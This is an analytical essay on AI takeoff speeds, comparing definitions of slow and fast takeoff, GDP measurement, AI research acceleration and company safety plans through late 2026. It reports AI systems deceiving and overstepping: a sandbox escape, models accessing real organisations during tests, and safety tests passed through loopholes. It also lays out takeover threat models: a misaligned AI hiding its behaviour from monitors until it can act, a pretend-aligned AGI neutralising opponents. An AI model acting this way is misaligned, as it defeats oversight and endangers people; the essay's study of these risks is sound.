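Christiano's own figures support Kokotajlo's case more than either of them acknowledged. Spain's population growth barely rose between 1500 and 1700, even though Spain conquered much of the Americas. Britain's growth shows that something unusual was happening in Europe, but someone watching only Spain's growth would have had little warning of its conquests. This is only one case, and population is a crude measure of output.

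### How quickly can AI spread?

Barnett offered further support for Kokotajlo's argument in a comment on the post, citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They write that technologies with very wide uses, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer, require costly restructuring. Firms have to replace equipment and reorganise work before they see the full benefit, so a major invention may at first reduce output and productivity. GDP could therefore be misleading early in a takeoff, as well as slow to reflect it.

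Christiano thought AI would spread much faster than those technologies. In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo described a conversation in which Christiano gave examples of how AI could greatly shorten product development. Companies could then deploy each generation of AI, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but still believed that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where the point of no return comes before faster growth.

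Christiano's argument depends on how fast companies deploy AI relative to how fast AI improves. If companies deploy AI twice as fast but researchers also produce new generations twice as fast, each generation has no more time than before to affect the economy.

Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep economic growth on trend, at about 5 percent a year, until some AI is powerful enough to get around the barriers, and he thinks that AI will also be powerful enough to kill everyone. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. An AI that does the design work in an hour would therefore save almost no time. AI may also be able to drive cars long before governments allow self-driving cars on the roads.

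This is convincing for medicine and transport, but less so for software, research and other office work, where companies can often use AI without asking permission. Countries also regulate differently, and one that allowed rapid automation could grow quickly while others hesitated. Regulation is therefore much better evidence that acceleration will be delayed than that there will be none before the end.

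### What real GDP leaves out

The way statisticians measure growth is a separate problem. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, noted that real US GDP, meaning GDP adjusted for price changes, has grown only about sixfold since 1960. That seemed far too low to him, given that he had a laptop and a smartphone. He explains that when a product becomes extremely cheap, it counts for very little in later figures, so the total is dominated by goods that technology has not made much cheaper, such as housing. GDP could therefore look smooth even after a huge jump in AI.

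In a simple example, a basket of goods costs $100, half for computing and half for housing. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. Someone with $100 can buy about 1.8 baskets in the first case and almost 2 in the second, so the further thousandfold drop in the price of computing raises their purchasing power by only about 10 percent.

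Since 1996, official US figures have used chain-weighting, which updates the weights every year instead of fixing them. This can change the result enormously. If people keep spending half their money on computing and half on housing, real output grows by:

| Valued at | Computing 10 times cheaper | Computing 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 5.5-fold | 5,000-fold |
| New prices | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
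| Chain-weighted prices | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |

So chain-weighting can show a technological revolution that barely appears when output is valued at new prices. But this depends on people buying vastly more computing as it gets cheaper. If they always want computing and housing in the same proportions, all three methods give between 1.8-fold and 2-fold growth, because housing limits how much better off they can become.

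In that case GDP does not misstate living standards. One commenter made a similar point in reply to Wentworth. Wentworth accepted the mathematics but said he was not using GDP to measure welfare. For Kokotajlo's purposes, computing that is 10,000 times cheaper could transform politics and war even if it only doubles GDP.

New products are even harder to account for because they have no earlier price. Another commenter imagined a pill that adds thirty healthy years to people's lives. GDP would rise a lot if the pill started out expensive and got cheaper. If it were almost free from the start, it would add little to GDP and eliminate much of the healthcare industry, so measured growth might even be negative.

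Measuring output at old prices does not solve the problem. If someone invented a way to make caviar very cheaply and a car that ran on it, output measured at today's prices would soar, but the world would look much the same.

### Faster AI research, ordinary growth

By late 2026, there was evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

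The exact figure is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

World output is growing at about 3 percent a year, as one would expect from Kokotajlo's argument about delays, and some economists expect the delay to continue. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

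Others allow for much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Even that is below the 19 percent needed for GDP to double in four years.

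Ordinary growth in 2026 may partly reflect the limits of what AI can do, as well as slow deployment. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and AI may not yet be good enough at messier work to transform the economy.

More importantly, growth figures are evidence about only one of Kokotajlo's two delays. They show that AI can improve quickly for some time without much effect on GDP, but not how long a dangerous AI would need to cause a point of no return. Christiano could also accept everything that has happened so far and still expect growth to speed up while people have time to respond.

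The order matters most if powerful AI arrives soon. In Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' scenario *AI 2040* (2026), superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the US and Chinese governments acted to delay it. If that date is right and Moll and Imas are right about growth until then, the economy will be growing by no more than about 5 percent a year when superintelligence arrives. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth would already be far above normal by 2030, but people might have very little time left to act on that warning.

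## Which takeoff is judged safe under each definition?

If economic growth could speed up too late to warn anyone, people need another way to tell a safer takeoff from a more dangerous one. Each definition comes with its own idea of what would make takeoff safer.

### Time to react

According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. He thought a slow one would give governments and other institutions decades to react, and would let developers test gradually more powerful systems without any one test endangering humanity.

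But people also have to do the right work in that time. Barnett mentions that some critics would measure takeoff by the work needed to align AI, which means getting it to reliably do what people intend. Suppose that work takes 1,000 researcher-years. A hundred researchers could not finish it in a five-year takeoff, but 2,000 could finish it in the first six months of a one-year takeoff if they could divide it up. The shorter takeoff would then be safer. This measure is hard to apply because nobody knows how much work alignment needs.

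### Learning from weaker systems

Barnett argued in 2019 that whether a takeoff is continuous matters more for safety than how long it takes. His main example was an AI that behaves well in testing and turns against people later. If one system could suddenly become far more capable than everything else, developers would have to get its goals right the first time. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only slightly better than earlier ones, including those that monitor it. Developers could shut down systems that misbehave, and a failure would look more like the release of Windows Vista than a sudden conquest of the world.

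Barnett did not think a continuous takeoff would remove every danger. He noted that Western European countries used rifles to gain a large advantage over others, even though rifles improved only gradually. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) also argued from historical cases that one project could come to dominate without a sudden jump.

A commenter objected that a misaligned AI too weak to win has no reason to reveal itself. It could behave well, subtly influence the design of later systems, and wait until most AIs were misaligned. Barnett replied that before any AI succeeded, another would try and fail, and developers would learn from that failure.

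That reply assumes that some AIs will misjudge their chances. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to hide 95 percent of what it is doing will not try anything, because it would risk getting caught, but can act once it is able to hide everything. A small gain in ability could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour, even if progress is continuous.

### One project or many

In a distributed takeoff, no single project can impose its will on everyone else, but a commenter on Barnett's list found competing systems the most worrying case. Competition would push developers to improve their systems quickly. If one system won, it would have whatever goals had helped it win, and those probably wouldn't be good for humanity. If none won, the systems might put nearly all available resources into competing and leave little for people.

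A takeoff with a single leader also has a safety advantage, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Whoever has the first transformative AI controls the whole process, so a careful developer could do everything right without lobbying governments. In a slower takeoff, safety depends more on government and corporate policy.

Suppose ten independent projects each have a 2 percent chance of making a potentially catastrophic mistake. The chance that at least one does so is 18 percent, so a single project with a 10 percent chance would be safer. But this assumes that one project's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the other nine can contain the damage, having many projects may be much safer.

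### A world already on alert

Christiano expected weaker AI to change the world so much before AGI arrived that almost everyone would already be paying attention. Yudkowsky doubted that attention would lead to useful action. The world noticed COVID-19, he said, but US drug regulators kept to their usual slow pace, and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses.

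People can also become alert without faster growth. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Economic growth was still ordinary at the time. Christiano's reason for thinking a slow takeoff safer could therefore apply even to a takeoff that is fast by his own test.

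### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by the crucial period, the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he calls a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in that period:

- **Warning shots:** smaller alignment failures happen before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
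- **Diverse systems:** the important AIs differ from one another, instead of all being adapted from the same trained model.
- **Awareness of risk:** far more people are far more worried about AI.
- **Many leading projects:** progress is spread widely, instead of being concentrated in a few projects.
- **A strange world:** many important things are happening fast, and new technologies have changed the strategic situation in ways people did not expect.

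The definition has no precise test. Kokotajlo accepts this because he would rather try to refine a definition that captures what matters than use a precise one that doesn't. He also likes that the definition prompts people to ask whether some conditions could hold without the others.

Kokotajlo doesn't say how to weigh the conditions, so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a takeoff that meets three of them is slow. It is also hard to know when the crucial period is. The events of 2026 matter a great deal if the first potential point of no return comes in 2028, but may hardly matter if it comes in 2045.

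One commenter proposed adding foreseeability to Kokotajlo's list, meaning that nobody creates an AI with a transformative ability when most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely within a year. Kokotajlo liked this and considered a broader category for how surprised the relevant people are. Another reader suggested adding cooperation, since developers and governments that listen to one another might agree to be more careful. Kokotajlo replied that he was increasingly convinced his list was incomplete.

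### Do all five conditions make people safer?

Awareness of risk is arguably the most important factor for safety, since people rarely fix a problem they don't take seriously. Warning shots help if developers find the cause of a failure, but can do harm if developers fix only the visible symptom and become overconfident.

Diversity among AI systems is dangerous if one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, but very valuable if the aligned systems can stop it. Suppose there are ten systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If they are copies of one model, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten are misaligned, and otherwise none are. If they are fully independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 65 percent, but the chance that most of them are falls to about 1 in 7,000.

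The fifth condition, strangeness, is the hardest to defend. When many things change at once, plans go out of date and governments can give each problem less attention. Strangeness also conflicts with foreseeability, because Kokotajlo's strange world is partly one that people failed to predict. Visible upheaval might make people less complacent, but that benefit would come from awareness, which is already on the list. Strangeness makes more sense as part of what people mean by a slow takeoff than as a reason to think one is safe.

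### Two scenarios where the definitions disagree

Kokotajlo gives two scenarios to show how far his definition can differ from the GDP-doubling test.

In the first scenario, which could be called delayed growth, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI is already very profitable, research is visibly accelerating and everyone is alarmed. There are many warning shots, leading projects and different AI systems. Then someone creates an AGI that only pretends to be aligned. It needs much less time to neutralise its opponents than companies need to deploy robots and self-driving cars, so the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. AI research then accelerates so much that growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no period of 30 percent growth in between.

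In the other scenario, the government project, a government partners with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. They build a human-level AGI by making existing designs much larger. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, so it can't replace many workers. But it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, perhaps by persuading the government that certain safeguards are sufficient. The point of no return soon passes. High costs, scarce computing power and the safeguards then hold back the economy, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year.

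Kokotajlo gives verdicts only for his own definition and Christiano's. The others in this table are inferences from his descriptions:

| Definition | Delayed-growth scenario | Government-project scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | slow | fast |
| GDP-doubling test | fast | slow |
| Bostrom's clock time | fast or moderate | probably moderate |
| Barnett's continuity | continuous, at least until AGI | probably discontinuous |
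| Local or distributed | distributed, at least until AGI | local |

People pass the point of no return in both scenarios. The GDP-doubling test misses the danger in the government project, but the five conditions do not prevent disaster in the delayed-growth scenario either. A world that meets those conditions has a better chance of avoiding disaster, though people can still fail to use that chance.

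### What if alignment is simply too hard?

Yudkowsky expects that when an early AI starts avoiding behaviour its operators would notice and dislike, the operators will mostly be pleased. If they do recognise the danger and stop, he expects that they will fail to align the AI and that someone else will go ahead anyway.

A reply to Barnett describes how this could happen even to a very careful company several years ahead of its rivals. The company's systems keep failing safety tests, and nobody knows how to fix the underlying problem, so more time and more warning shots would only lead to more failed tests. Eventually the company loses its lead, ignores some of the tests, or keeps patching the system until it passes them because of a loophole.

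If alignment is extremely hard, a slower takeoff helps only if people use the time to stop building more powerful AI and to prevent everyone else from building it. If alignment is easy, most kinds of takeoff will turn out well. The speed and shape of takeoff matter most if alignment is difficult but achievable, because a few more years or one well-understood failure could then determine whether people succeed.

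### The case for starting soon

Some people who want a slow takeoff also want it to begin soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument for this. Neither of the two people who wrote it worked at OpenAI, and neither fully accepts the argument. It has four premises:

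1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. It is more likely if takeoff starts soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely.

The argument for short timelines is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Nobody in this debate claims that short timelines are good in themselves. A slow takeoff that starts later would be better than one that starts soon, because people would have more time beforehand.

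One reason is that coordination may get harder as more companies join the race, particularly if some are in China. The other is "compute overhang", computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. If a government banned large training runs for five years while chips kept improving, developers could make a much bigger jump when the ban ended. A commenter replied that chip production depends on a fragile international supply chain, so governments might be able to slow down hardware too, in which case a pause need not create an overhang.

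Time during takeoff is valuable because researchers can study very powerful systems directly. One commenter guessed that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later. On that estimate, a pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. Someone else estimated that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten months now, which would make the pause a net loss.

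The post's writers said the premise they understood least was that people can get through takeoff safely. That premise relies on companies slowing down once they see dangerous abilities, and on each generation of AI helping to align the next. But checking a system's alignment may become much harder once the system is more capable than the people checking it.

A more basic objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can speed up AI development and hope that takeoff will then be slow. The person who raised this compared two possible worlds, with invented chances of survival:

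| | Companies speed up | Companies don't speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
| Overhang matters and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 25% | 3% |

With these numbers, speeding up is the better choice unless the first world is at least 98 percent likely. But this result depends almost entirely on the jump from 5 to 50 percent, and the commenter gives little reason to expect so large a benefit. If using up the overhang improves survival only slightly, while haste leaves safety research unfinished, speeding up is the worse choice.

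### What AI companies assume

Google DeepMind's safety plan also depends on a kind of continuity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. It does not assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time.

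This lets DeepMind test its methods on current systems and prepare for the next few steps rather than for an arbitrarily powerful AI. The plan can still work despite some surprises, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. For example, a model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step.

There is fairly good evidence that broad measures of ability can be predicted. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Owen (2024) found errors of up to 20 points when predicting broad benchmark scores for models with ten times the computing power. Individual tasks are less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90 percent correct, and their two examples followed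 roughly tenfold increases in computing power.

They also acknowledge that a new research paradigm could break the trend, and that someone outside the company could find a cheap way to make a widely used model much more capable.

Progress that is continuous when measured against research effort can still be very fast in calendar time. Suppose each step in capability takes 1,000 researcher-years. A company with 1,000 researchers takes one step a year, but if its AI can do the work of 50,000 researchers, each step takes about a week. DeepMind would call this progress continuous, even though governments would have almost no time to react. Under DeepMind's plan, AI will have to speed up safety work as well, so the plan's safety depends on whether people can trust AI to do that work.

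OpenAI put more emphasis on releasing its systems. In early 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it expected AGI to arrive at a single, discontinuous moment. OpenAI had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn from real use and society has time to adapt.

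Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, questioned what OpenAI meant by "continuous". *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* notes that forecasters usually use the word for progress that follows its past trend. This is Barnett's definition, and it allows very fast progress, but OpenAI's argument about giving society time to adapt also needs progress to be slow enough for that.

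By 2026 OpenAI still defended iterative deployment, but in a more cautious form. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests missed and that appeared only when staff used a new model internally. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring.

This is a good example of learning from a weaker system, but it also shows that a model can cause trouble before its public release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In October, the company said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says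 it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

### The five conditions in late 2026

Warning shots have already happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as one of two developments that underscored the growing risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organisations during tests. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. These failures support Barnett's view that some systems will misbehave early enough for developers to learn from them, but they are much weaker evidence about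 an AI that is patient enough to hide.

**Diversity** is partial. Several companies train their own models, so the leading systems are not all copies of one another. But in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes just two main classes of alignment training in practical use, each with known weaknesses, so different models may fail in similar ways.

**Awareness of risk** is high inside at least one leading company. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. But Kokotajlo's condition requires alarm far beyond the companies.

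There are **many leading projects** in the sense that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have models capable enough to cause the incidents above. But the field is still fairly concentrated in a handful of large companies, and AI that speeds up research could widen the gaps between them.

The world is strange in some areas and ordinary in others. An internal OpenAI model has disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem, and Pachocki says AI is transforming computer security. He also expects further jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three years. But world output is growing at its usual rate. So far this looks more like the delayed-growth scenario than the government project, because the warnings have come from AI systems' results and their developers' statements, well before any sign of takeoff in GDP.
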